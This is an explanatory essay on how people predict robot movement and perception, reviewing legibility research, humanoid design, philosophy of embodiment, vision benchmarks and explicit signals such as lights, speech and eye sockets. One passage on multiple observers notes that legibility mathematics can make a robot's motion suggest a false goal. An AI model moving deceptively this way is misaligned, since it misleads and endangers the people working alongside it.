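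Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, tested both kinds of timing in a task where people took six wooden cubes, one at a time, from a partner across a table. They measured the delay between the partner lifting a cube and the person starting to reach for it. When a human partner handed over the cube at the natural spot near the middle, people began to reach after an average of 0.23 seconds, well before the partner's hand arrived. When the partner always handed it over 20 cm to one side, the delay rose to 0.53 seconds. People evidently combined what they saw of the movement with what they expected.

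The researchers then replaced the human with JAST, a humanoid, or JAHIR, a bare industrial arm fixed to the table. With both robots, people reached sooner when the robot's hand followed a minimum-jerk movement than when its joints followed a trapezoidal one. The layout of the robot's joints also affected when people reached.

Reaching early is better evidence of prediction than a rating would be, because the person has acted on a guess about what the robot will do. But each robot always used the same handover position, so the results don't show that people were better at predicting where the cube would go. The two kinds of movement differed in path as well as speed. The benefit extended to an industrial arm with no head or torso, which is the most useful finding for a designer.

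### Responding to a movement and understanding it

Most research on human-like robot movement has measured motor interference, which is less directly related to prediction. In the standard experiment, a participant swings one arm from side to side while watching someone else's arm move up and down. Interference occurs when the participant's arm begins to stray up and down too. According to *Atypical interference effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions*, Kilner and colleagues found in 2003 that a real human caused more interference than a robot did. They later found that minimum-jerk movement caused more interference than movement at a constant speed, although another team's results did not fit this pattern.

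Other experiments suggest that how a robot moves matters more than the fact that it is a machine. In *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction*, participants moved their own hands after watching a human or a humanoid robot. The robot's movement influenced theirs as much as the human's did when its speed rose and fell as a human's does, but had no such influence otherwise. *Moving Just Like You*, which compared people's responses to a human and the robots JAST and JAHIR, attributes interference to similarity between how the agent and the observer can move.

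Some engineers treat these results as evidence that human-like robots are easier to predict. *Bioinspired Implementation and Assessment of a Remote-Controlled Robot* makes that claim and then discusses studies of motor interference. People who connect interference with prediction often argue that we understand an action partly by simulating it with our own motor system, and that interference is a side effect of this. They may be right, but an experiment with an arm that only waves up and down can't test whether people identify a goal, because the arm isn't reaching for anything. To support the connection, researchers would need to show that people who experience more interference from a robot also predict its next action better.

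Brain studies leave a similar gap. *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy, likability* (Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016) describes how Saygin and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains as they watched a human, a mechanical-looking robot and an android perform actions. The android, which looked human but moved mechanically, produced a distinctive brain response. Saygin's team interpreted this as prediction error, the brain's reaction when what people see doesn't match what they expected.

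If that interpretation is correct, people expect a robot that looks human to move like a human, and are surprised when it doesn't. But a viewer could be surprised by the android's stiff arm and still know exactly what it was picking up. The scans show that the movement was unexpected, which is relevant to predictability, but they don't show whether anyone misread the goal.

Castro-González and colleagues' own experiment separated form from movement more cleanly. People played noughts and crosses with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and saw either its whole body or just one arm, with the rest hidden behind a curtain. The arm moved either in a smooth arc or in short steps at right angles. Among the 34 people in the main comparison, smooth movement made the robot more likeable whether or not its body was visible, but people found it most unpleasant when they could see its whole body and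 it moved smoothly. The researchers asked about liking, trust and how alive the robot seemed, but did not test whether players could tell which square Baxter was reaching for.

### Joints that turn further than human ones

Some humanoids can move in ways that people wouldn't expect from their shape. In a 2024 video introducing its electric Atlas, Boston Dynamics showed the robot getting up from the floor by swinging its legs round in a way that human hips don't allow. It then turned its head and body to face the other way. Rotating joints like these are useful in a factory because a robot that can turn at the waist can reach a shelf behind it without walking round.

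They also make human experience a poor guide to what the robot will do. In the model, the observer estimates V_G, the most efficient way of reaching each goal, from how a human body moves, whereas the robot plans with its own joints. Suppose such a robot is facing the sink and the cup is on the table behind it. A person would expect it to step round before reaching. If its upper body spins round while its feet stay still, someone standing beside it may have no time to avoid its arm.

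HERB is the nearest test case, and its viewers tried to allow for its body but disagreed about how. With a convincing humanoid, people might not even try, because they would see no reason to think that the waist was unusual. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same humanoid with and without visible rotating joints and asking where its hand will go. A designer could restrict the robot to human ranges of movement whenever someone is nearby. This would slow its work around people but make its shape a better guide to its movements.

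### Anticipation borrowed from animation

Film animators make drawn characters easier to read by using anticipation, in which a character looks at a thing, or draws back slightly, before acting on it. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, applied this principle to a common fault in robots, which often stand still while they calculate a movement and then start suddenly. Even robotics researchers had mistaken a calculating robot for an idle one and nearly been hit by its arm.

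Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short films of PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. In each film, the robot opened a door, delivered a drink, asked someone to plug it in or showed a person into a room. In some versions it first showed forethought, for example by looking round the door handle and scratching its head. The researchers asked 273 people what the robot was trying to do and how sure they were.

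Forethought raised people's average certainty from 5.20 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale. It also made the robot seem more appealing and approachable, but did not significantly increase the share of correct answers (p = .37). Accuracy varied far more by task, with 84% of answers correct for the door and 29% for showing someone into a room.

The experiment measured correctness crudely, by checking whether an answer contained one of two keywords. For the last task these were "direct" and "greet", so someone who wrote that the robot was showing a guest the way would have been marked wrong. Viewers also had no time pressure, and anticipation might help people answer sooner even if they would eventually have been right without it. Still, the experiment shows people becoming more confident without becoming more accurate, which could make them less careful around the robot in a real kitchen.

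In some films, PR2 also reacted to the outcome, slumping away after a failure or rolling off briskly after a success. People rated it as more competent and intelligent when it reacted than when it didn't (4.72 compared with 3.86), whether or not it had succeeded. Showing disappointment tells people that something has gone wrong, but it also made the robot seem more capable.

A human signal also does not necessarily keep its meaning when a machine copies it. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) used Geister, a board game in which players want their opponent to capture some pieces but not others. They asked eight men to move a piece in a way that would invite the opponent to take it, and many of them paused for longer before lifting it. When a small robot arm made the same pause, ten observers rated it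 as more intelligent, but they were not significantly more likely to think it wanted to lose the piece. The groups were small and the researchers made many comparisons, so the result is tentative.

### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

A robot's movement can reveal what it has inferred as well as what it will do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, the software guesses which object they want, and the arm helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the arm's most efficient movement looks the same for both. The user can't tell whether the software has guessed correctly, so they keep steering in case it hasn't.

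The team's software chooses a new movement 30 times a second, which leaves no time to plan and score a complete path. For each possible movement, it compares how likely a user would be to make it if they wanted the guessed object with how likely it would be if they wanted the object most easily confused with that one. It scores the movement by adding its progress towards the guessed object to this difference multiplied by a weight, λ, and then picks the movement with the highest score. When λ is zero, the arm ignores legibility. The software also takes more control when it is confident in its guess and the arm is close to the object, and leaves more to the user otherwise.

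Twenty people tried an on-screen simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants said which target they thought the robot had inferred. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how intuitive the robot was and how well they had worked with it.

| Weight on legibility | Named the inferred target | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
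| None (λ = 0) | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Medium (λ = 5) | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| High (λ = 10) | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With two targets, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people learned almost nothing from the efficient movement. A medium weight made the robot's inference clear to nearly everyone. A higher weight made the robot seem more intuitive but did not improve collaboration ratings, and some participants found it too assertive.

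These results are unusually direct because participants judged what the robot believed, and their answers could be checked against the software's record. But the task made the robot easy to read. There were only two targets, and participants knew which one they wanted, so anyone who assumed the robot had understood them would be right whenever it had done so.

Fifteen other people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible movement, they pushed the joystick 27% less and rated the arm as more intuitive (8.25 compared with 5.08), but each reach took 12% longer. The team did not stop the real arm to ask people which box it had inferred, partly for safety, but the drop in joystick use suggests people recognised when they could leave the work to the robot.

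Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible movement should make such a mistake easier to notice, but the software takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

### Passing a robot in a corridor

People often need to predict a robot's movements while they are moving themselves. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a corridor two metres wide while a Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot with one arm, came the other way. The robot used five programs. One made its destination clear, one only avoided collisions, and three signalled the side on which it would pass. Of those three, one picked a side at random. The other two adapted to the person, one by picking the side the person seemed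 less likely to take and the other, called Social Momentum, by reinforcing whichever side was already emerging.

For each encounter, the researchers calculated how long before the closest point the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did, and asked people to rate its competence from 1 to 9.

| What the robot signalled | Seconds before closest point | Robot's share of avoiding | Competence |
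|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, other adaptive program | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination didn't help because everyone could see that the robot was going to the other end of the corridor. The straight path there was already predictable and legible, but it didn't tell a person which way to step. People also changed speed less when the robot signalled a side. Local custom about which side to use does not fully explain the benefit, since the program that chose a side at random also produced early agreement.

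It is less certain that people understood the robot better. They gave similar answers for all five programs when asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where it wanted to go, possibly because "where" could mean the end of the corridor. The timing measure is also limited, because a robot that moves aside early puts the pair on a safe course even if the person has understood nothing, and the programs that produced early agreement also did more of the avoiding.

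Another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The safe course emerged 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before it with the other adaptive program, and 0.81 seconds before it with the program that signalled nothing. People's speed also changed less with Social Momentum than with no signal. But distracted people rated the three programs about the same. They may have responded to the robot's movement without forming much of an opinion about it, or they may have had less attention for the questionnaire.

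Goyal and colleagues model inattention by dividing the costs by a number, λ, which is unrelated to the weight in Liu's software. In the example of the two cups, setting λ to 2 would reduce the observer's belief after one unit from 0.69 to 0.60 for the straight path and from 0.77 to 0.64 for the sideways one. A distracted person would learn less from either path, but would still learn more from the sideways one. The robot in the corridor did not adjust λ to the person it met. The researchers leave that for later work.

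Although the Stretch has no shoulders or legs, it got people to step aside sooner by changing its path. A humanoid could also turn its torso before stepping sideways, as a person does, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

### Where the model fails

The calculation depends on knowing which movements the observer considers efficient. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that earlier methods all relied on hand-designed observer models, and proposes learning the model from data instead. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest having people demonstrate the movements they expect, or letting them get used to how the robot moves. They report that familiarity helped in early tests, but much less when the movement was unnatural. Each of HERB's five viewers expected something different, so a model fitted to the average person might suit none of them.

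The observer's position matters too. Someone facing the robot across the counter sees a sideways swing clearly, but someone at the end of the counter sees the hand moving towards or away from them, which is harder to judge. Roboticists can calculate how a path looks from one person's viewpoint, but a path that suits one person may mislead another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers situations with several observers, including cases where the robot should keep its goal unclear. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) showed that the same mathematics can be used to deceive observers by making a robot's movement suggest the wrong goal.

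Exaggeration may stop working when there are many possible goals. Suppose a third cup is added to the example at (0, 5), directly ahead and also 5 units away, and the robot wants that one. After the hand moves one unit straight ahead, the observer's belief in the middle cup is only 0.39, barely above the initial one in three. If the hand moves one unit to the right instead, that belief falls to 0.29, and belief in the right-hand cup rises to 0.54. Moving to either side suggests a neighbouring cup, so the robot's best option is to reach straight, even though the person must wait to see which cup it wants. On crowded shelves, where many objects have neighbours on both sides, a word or a light may show the goal more clearly than any movement.

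A robot that is wiping the counter, keeping its balance or looking round for the cup isn't moving towards a single goal. The formula still divides all of the observer's belief among the goals on its list, so one of them can look likely even if none is right. Researchers have extended the method to gestures and to tasks with several steps, but someone still has to list the possibilities in advance.

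That is a particular problem for robots that run on learned programs. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the legibility score with a neural network that generates paths, so learned movement can be legible when the designers know the goals. But a vision-language-action model may have no separate record of its goal to put into the formula. If it has learned from videos of people, it may reach for the cup in a smooth, human-like way whether or not it has located the cup.

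## Whether a human-like body gives an AI human-like perception

Some researchers would reply that copying human movement is not enough and that the likeness has to go deeper. If a machine had a body like a person's and learned about the world through it, it might come to see the kitchen much as a person does, and people could then understand it in the way they understand each other. The argument has three steps:

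1. What a creature perceives, and the concepts it forms, depend on its body.
2. A machine with a human-like body would therefore perceive a world similar to the one people perceive.
3. People can understand a perceived world that is similar to their own.

If all three steps are true, people should find a humanoid easier to understand than a machine of another shape. The steps come from different writers, some of whom also raise objections.

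### Where the argument comes from

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll believed that every animal lives in its own world, or Umwelt, which *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) defines as everything the animal perceives and does. His best-known example is the tick, which responds to only a few things in the meadow when it hunts. The female is blind and deaf. She waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin of all mammals gives off, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and starts to drink. She has no sense of taste and will swallow any liquid at the right temperature.

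The tick is good evidence for the first step, because her sense organs limit what she can respond to. Von Uexküll thought the same was true of people. He points out that when someone lifts a cup to their mouth, it grows larger to the eye but stays the same size to the hand. People don't notice it growing because touch overrides sight.

The third step draws most on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which argues that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sonar, which resembles no human sense, so a person who tries to imagine a bat's experience imagines only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. To know what an experience is like, a person has to be able to take up the point of view of the creature having it, and Nagel thinks this gets harder the more the creature differs from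 the person.

Defenders of human form also quote section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes that we can say something sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". He makes the same point about thinking in a later section. On this view, the word "sees" gets its use partly from resemblance to a human, so it makes no sense to ask whether a stone sees.

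In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1994), Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein turned the first two steps into a plan for Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was to learn to think by building on its bodily experiences. They drew on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who hold that abstract thought grows out of physical experience and that language still reflects this, as when people "confront" a fact or "base" a view on something. If that is right, a machine without a human-like body would lack the experiences behind much of what people say. So Cog was to have a symmetrical torso that could lose its balance, and it was to feel whether it was leaning and feel relief when it relaxed.

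Brooks also had the observer in mind. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," he told MIT's newspaper (*Can a robot teach us how people learn?*, MIT News, 1994).

### Necessary or sufficient

Joanna Bryson, who later wrote the essay against humanising robots, worked on Cog as a student. *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995) gives the group's view that nothing can have human-like intelligence without a similar body and similar formative experiences. The argument for humanoids needs a human-like body to be sufficient, or at least to contribute a great deal by itself, but the Cog group claimed only that it was necessary. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) list embodiment as one of four foundations of intelligence, alongside development, social interaction and the integration of different senses and skills, so installing a program in a human-shaped shell provides at most one of the four.

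Von Uexküll's theory also gives little reason to think that a human-like body would give a robot human-like perception. Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that a creature's world, or Umwelt, depends on its physiology, behaviour and surroundings, and is unique to each individual. A humanoid's shell copies the outline of the human body but not its internal physiology. Von Uexküll would in any case have refused to discuss a robot's Umwelt. He wrote that a living subject can be compared only to the engineer who operates a machine, not to the machine itself.

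Nagel writes that if he could look and behave like a wasp or a bat without changing his fundamental structure, his experiences would be nothing like theirs. By the same reasoning, looking and behaving like a person would not by itself give a machine experiences like a person's.

Wittgenstein's remark is also weaker support than it seems. In brackets, he explains "resembles" as "behaves like", without mentioning a face or two arms. A few sections later he asks the reader to imagine a stone having sensations, and then to look at a wriggling fly, to which the idea of pain at once seems to apply, though a fly looks less like a person than a shop-window dummy does. He allows that people speak of dolls as being in pain, but calls this a secondary use of the word. His original remark is also about when it makes sense to say that something sees, so it gives no reason to think that building a thing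 in human shape would cause it to see what people see.

The writers people cite for the second step therefore give it little support. It could still be true, and the way to find out is to examine a humanoid's inputs and outputs.

### The senses of a humanoid

Brooks and Stein were stricter than most about what a human-like body has to include. They wanted their robot, Cog, to have eyes that could jump to a new point three times a second and rest there for a quarter of a second, as human eyes do. They also planned strain gauges on the spine to sense its posture, heat and current sensors on the motors to measure how hard it had been working, and conductive rubber to give the arms a sense of touch. Their first prototype fell far short of this plan. It was a torso with no arms, no hearing and only black-and-white vision.

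The table compares their plan with a person and with the G1, a humanoid about as tall as a child that the Chinese company Unitree has sold since 2024. Unitree's specification lists an Intel depth camera and a Livox laser scanner, and the table uses the angles that Intel and Livox give.

| Sense | Person | Cog as planned | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Two eyes covering over 180 degrees, sharp only in the centre | Two eyes covering close to 180 degrees, sharp only in the centre | One forward camera covering 87 degrees in depth mode |
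| Distance | Judged from both eyes, movement and familiar sizes | Judged from both eyes | Measured by the camera in front and by the laser all round |
| Hearing | Two ears | Four microphones | Four microphones |
| Touch | Skin over the whole body | Rubber sensors on the arms, later on the body | Optional sensors in the hands |
| Body sense | Muscles, joints and inner ear | Joint positions, strain, motor heat and current | Joint positions and a motion sensor |

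The G1 robot has a head, two arms and two legs, but it can measure distances behind its back, and it can feel a kettle against its forearm only through the resistance at its joints. The robot Cog had no legs, but in some ways it was designed to be more like a person.

The eyes of the Cog prototype show why human-like perception matters to an observer. Each eye had two cameras, one covering 115 degrees and the other 20, and the computer reduced every image to 128 pixels across. A cup 8 cm wide and two metres away spans about 2.3 degrees, so it would have been two or three pixels wide in the first image and about 15 in the second. Cog would therefore have had to turn its eyes towards the cup to make out what it was, as a person does, because human sight is sharp only in the centre. An ordinary camera is about equally sharp across the whole picture, so a robot with one can recognise the cup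 near the edge of its view without turning. An observer can therefore learn less about what that robot has noticed from the direction of its head.

This supports copying the way the human eye works. But a designer could do that on a wheeled base, and most humanoid bodies leave it out.

### One program in several bodies

Two machines with identical sensors can still register different things, as with the robots that did and didn't have a world model. Conversely, developers now train a single vision-language-action model on data from many robots and use it to control bodies of different shapes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could control Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, in tasks it had been trained to do only on ALOHA 2, a pair of arms fixed to a table. What the model had learned about those tasks therefore did not come from having a human shape.

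The two robots may represent a scene somewhat differently, because their cameras sit in different places and they can make different movements. A defender of the shared-body argument could say that a network trained entirely in one body would depend on that body much more. That may be true, but then the training history would be what mattered. This is what Bryson meant by formative experiences, and in this respect most humanoids are very unlike people. A child learns to walk in the body it will keep, whereas Biswas said in the conversation AIhub published that most modern humanoids walk with learned controllers, which developers train in simulation before transferring them to the real machine.

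### Concepts learned without a body

Brooks and Stein remark that HAL 9000, perhaps the most human of all the robots in fiction, did not have a body. Language models, which also lack bodies, now make it possible to test whether concepts depend on having one. If concepts do, a system that has learned only from text should have very different concepts from a human's.

On several measures, a human-like body doesn't give an AI human-like perception. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context and examined their internal representations. These converged on a shared structure that predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of human brain activity. Changde Du and colleagues found something similar for everyday objects in a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study. They repeatedly gave models three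 objects and asked which was the odd one out. From millions of these choices, they derived 66 dimensions. People could interpret many of them, and the dimensions grouped objects much as people do.

A system could have the same concept of a cup as a person and still fail to detect one on the counter. Asking a model to choose the odd one out of a cup, a kettle and a sparrow therefore tests whether it can distinguish kinds of things, but not whether it can find the cup behind the kettle.

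The lack of a body also shows in how AI models rate words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. People had rated each word on qualities such as how emotional it is, how easily it brings a picture to mind, how much they experience the thing through touch or smell, and which part of the body they use to act on it. Both models agreed closely with people about emotion and similar matters, but less well about the senses and action. In a fuller version that Qihui Xu and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, the agreement was weakest for action.

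The first step predicts this result, which is the best evidence for the shared-body argument in the literature on language models. But GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and the researchers link the gain to that visual training. The improvement even extended to touch. GPT-4 has no hands, so it must have learned something about how things feel from pictures of them and from what people write. At least part of what GPT-3.5 lacked was data about the physical world, and a body is only one way to get that data.

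These models also dated from 2023, and rating a word is very different from seeing. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. It found that the models consistently grounded abstract concepts very differently from people, who are thought to ground them partly in sensation and feeling. But when the researchers looked inside two of the models, they found signs of features for sensation, movement and inner states. The models may therefore have the relevant knowledge but use it differently, which would be evidence against needing a body to acquire it.

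### Mistakes a person would not make

People who assume a humanoid perceives as they do will also expect it to make human mistakes. They will expect it to see less well in poor light or at a distance, and take for granted that it can do at a glance whatever any adult can.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects tasks of this easy kind. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave it to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants.

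Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that they fail at perceiving the picture rather than at reasoning about it.

The 73% doesn't measure how often a model misperceives an ordinary kitchen, because the test was built from known weak spots. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. None of the 18 models tested controlled a robot. Developers usually build a robot's program on a network of the same general type, often a smaller one, so robots probably have the same problem, though a robot can also step closer and look again.

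Other tests suggest that the errors have a pattern of their own. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models from different makers all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) on each of three runs. Among counting items, the share was 62%. So many failures would not coincide if each model's errors came from its own quirks. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first in 11 of the 21 abilities they tested.

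*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers what people grasp from a scene without working it out. It classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture implies and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The two most common errors were missing a decisive detail and mistaking one object, person or role for another. On questions about how a scene looks from an unusual viewpoint, 23% of the failures came from misjudging a line of sight. A person needs the same skill to tell whether a kettle hides a cup from a robot.

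*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published by Elorian, which helped build the test, includes a photograph of a library shelf with visible gaps and asks whether two more books would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three attempts each, and every time they wrongly answered that the books would not fit. A humanoid robot with this fault might hold a clean cup in front of a half-empty cupboard and report that there was no room. Someone watching would look for a human reason, such as that the robot meant a different cupboard or was being difficult. They might ask it to look again, which usually works with a distracted helper but would not have worked here.

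Elorian presumably chose striking cases. In Kelly's test, the best models got every group of questions right at least once, so asking again would often have helped. An observer can't easily tell which kind of error they are seeing.

The difference is sometimes reversed. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about the layout of a scene, including how movement changes it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. People and models answered different sets of questions, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

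| Question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thing is closer, or to the left | 87.2 | 94.2 | 89.5 |
| Which things are within a given distance | 71.3 | 85.6 | 80.6 |

People did worst when the movement changed the answer. When asked which of two things was in front after the movement, they were right only 54% of the time. Every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement, so they had failed to update their picture of the scene.

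A person would be wrong to trust a model's count of mugs just because people find counting easy, or to doubt its distance estimates just because people judge distance poorly. A humanoid body would probably encourage both mistakes because it suggests that the model has human strengths and weaknesses. No experiment has tested this directly, but a simple one could give people the same answers from a humanoid and from a camera on a pole, then ask which answers they would check.

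### Shared data and shared tasks

Machines and people agree about a great deal, and the results for language models suggest that this agreement comes from the training data. People with bodies wrote the text and took the photographs, and they wrote about cups as things to hold and drink from. A model that learns to predict what they wrote picks up some of their categories without having held anything. Shared tasks could have a similar effect. Any machine that has to fetch cups must distinguish a cup from its shadow and find the handle, whether it has fingers or a suction pad.

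The data explanation also accounts for some of the gaps. People rarely write down what they do without thinking, such as seeing that there is room on a shelf, and a caption seldom gives the number of mugs without steam. But on *FlowBench*, the models judged distances better than people did, despite having no special input about depth, which suggests that the data explanation may be too simple. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models' size, their data or something else was responsible.

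Figure argues that a human-like body helps a robot learn from video of people, so the body could still affect perception indirectly. But the reported gains from such training are in tasks completed, and a robot can get better at fetching cups without coming to see them as people do. To test whether the training makes perception more human-like, researchers could train one network with first-person human video and another without it, give both a test like Kelly's, and compare their mistakes with people's. If the video made the first network's mistakes more human-like, researchers could then use that network to run both a humanoid and a wheeled robot. Body shape would explain part of the effect only if the humanoid's mistakes were more human-like than the wheeled robot's.

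### Understanding a perceiver unlike oneself

Even if a humanoid's perception stays somewhat alien for years, Nagel's argument does not show that people can't understand it. His argument concerns what an experience is like for the one who has it. He sees no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's nervous system works, and he says a Martian who could not see could still understand lightning. He even allows that a blind person who finds objects by tapping a cane might get some idea of what a bat's sonar is like.

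The person waiting for the cup needs to know whether the robot has registered it and what the robot will do in response, not what it is like to be the robot, if it is like anything. Von Uexküll took a similar approach to the tick. He said he was interested only in the fact that she responds to butyric acid, not in how it smells to her. Knowing three signals, he could predict when she would drop, what she would do if she landed somewhere cold and what she would drink, even though her body is very unlike a human one. The viewers who learned to predict where Pepper would point did something similar, even if they had learned only a rule.

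It is harder to list the signals a robot responds to than those a tick responds to. A robot's makers know what its sensors can detect, but its neural network learns which features to pick out, and the makers may not know what those features are. Every tick also responds to the same three signals, whereas a software update can change what a robot recognises without changing its face.

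## Lights, text, sound and sensor displays

Designers can use explicit signals to show people what a robot can sense or what it will do next, instead of relying on its body. For example, two lines on a kitchen counter could mark where the camera's view ends, and a spoken phrase could announce that the arm is about to reach past the kettle. Such signals work on a machine of any shape, so they are the main alternative to a human-like body. But they have drawbacks, and people can misread them too.

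### Showing where the robot's view ends

Wang and colleagues, who asked people what Pepper could see, also tested four ways of showing them the edges of its view. The 41 participants wore a HoloLens 2, a headset with clear lenses that displays computer graphics over the wearer's view. They sat about 3.3 metres from Pepper and built a model aeroplane with screws and tools from a table in front of the robot. When they needed an item, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought Pepper could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves.

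One design made Pepper's eye sockets look deeper. Another put a block on each side of the eyes, like a horse's blinkers. A third extended those blocks from the eyes to the table, and the last placed separate blocks on the table at the edges of the camera's view.

| Indicator | Correct judgements | Seconds to answer | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 | 5.73 |
| Blocks near the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 | 5.32 |
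| Blocks from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 | 6.19 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 | 5.61 |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 | 5.85 |

Wang and colleagues compared each accuracy figure with the 50% expected from random guessing. A tougher baseline is to assume that Pepper sees the whole table. That assumption would have been right about 63% of the time, since an average of 2.5 of the four items were in view, and participants with no indicator were only slightly more accurate. Participants who saw the deeper sockets or the blocks on the table clearly beat this baseline, but those who saw the blocks near the eyes did not. The researchers did not test whether accuracy differed between designs, and with about 20 people in each group, the gap between the two designs that reached the table could be due to chance.

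Confidence hardly differed between the designs. People who misjudged Pepper's view without an indicator still rated their confidence at 5.57 out of 7, so they had little sense they might be wrong.

The socket design uses simple geometry. A line from the centre of the eyeball past the left rim of the socket, and another past the right rim, enclose the widest view the eye could have. Sinking the eyeball deeper narrows that angle, and the researchers sank Pepper's until it matched the camera's 54.4 degrees. If w is the width of the opening, the depth they needed is

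d = w ÷ (2 tan 27.2°) ≈ 0.97w

If the socket's opening is 4 cm wide, the centre of the eye has to be about 3.9 cm behind the rim. For a camera that covers 87 degrees, like the one in Unitree's G1, the depth would be only 2.1 cm. A manufacturer could mould such sockets into a robot's head, so this is the only one of the more accurate designs that people could use without a headset.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the sockets worked because they look natural and human-like, so people could work out the robot's view by starting from their own. If they are right, a human-like feature helped people understand a limit that humans don't have. But the experiment can't separate the sockets' likeness to human eyes from their other differences from the blocks. Putting the same recess around a bare lens on a pole could test the idea. Sockets would mislead people if the camera were in the robot's chest,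 because they would indicate the right width of view but the wrong direction.

The four people who misunderstood the blocks that ran from Pepper's eyes to the table mostly took the triangular panels for two cones of light marking what Pepper could see, when the panels marked what it couldn't. The headset encouraged this mistake because its lenses can add light to a scene but can't block any, so objects behind a panel stayed visible and seemed to be lit up. The four were also very confident, with an average rating of 6.5. A headset that films the room and shows it on a screen could hide the objects properly, and rectangular panels might look less like beams.

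That mistake was harder to make with the blocks on the table, but people took about five seconds longer to answer than with the panels. Some seemed to be working out how two free-standing walls related to Pepper's eyes.

All the participants came from the researchers' university. Their average age was 21, two thirds were men, and more than half had some experience of augmented reality. Everyone tried the plain robot, the sockets and the near-eye blocks, in varying order. Each person then tried only one of the two designs that reached the table, because either would have revealed the width of Pepper's view. By then people had already thought about that view three times, so practice may explain part of those two designs' advantage. But the experimenters never told anyone whether an answer was right, which limits how much people could have learned.

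Even a perfect display of the camera's view would solve only part of the perceptual belief problem. A display would have to use the software's own record to show what the software has registered. Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 system by Kobayashi's team that overlaid a humanoid's representation of obstacles on the real surroundings. In the kitchen, an outline around the cup would show the person that the robot had found it. A single outline around both the cup and kettle would show, before the arm moved, that the robot had mistaken them for one object.

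### Announcing the next action

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to signal its next move. Each of the 210 participants watched ten of 78 video clips, each about ten seconds long, that showed Spot turning, starting to walk, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. For each clip, they predicted what Spot would do next by choosing from six options.

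In some clips Spot gave no signal. In others it used body language, leaning or moving a limb towards the side it would turn to, or bowing, crouching or sitting to give way. The remaining clips used lights, a written phrase, a spoken phrase or a combination. Without a signal, people were right about 14% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They were right about 44% of the time with body language, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text.

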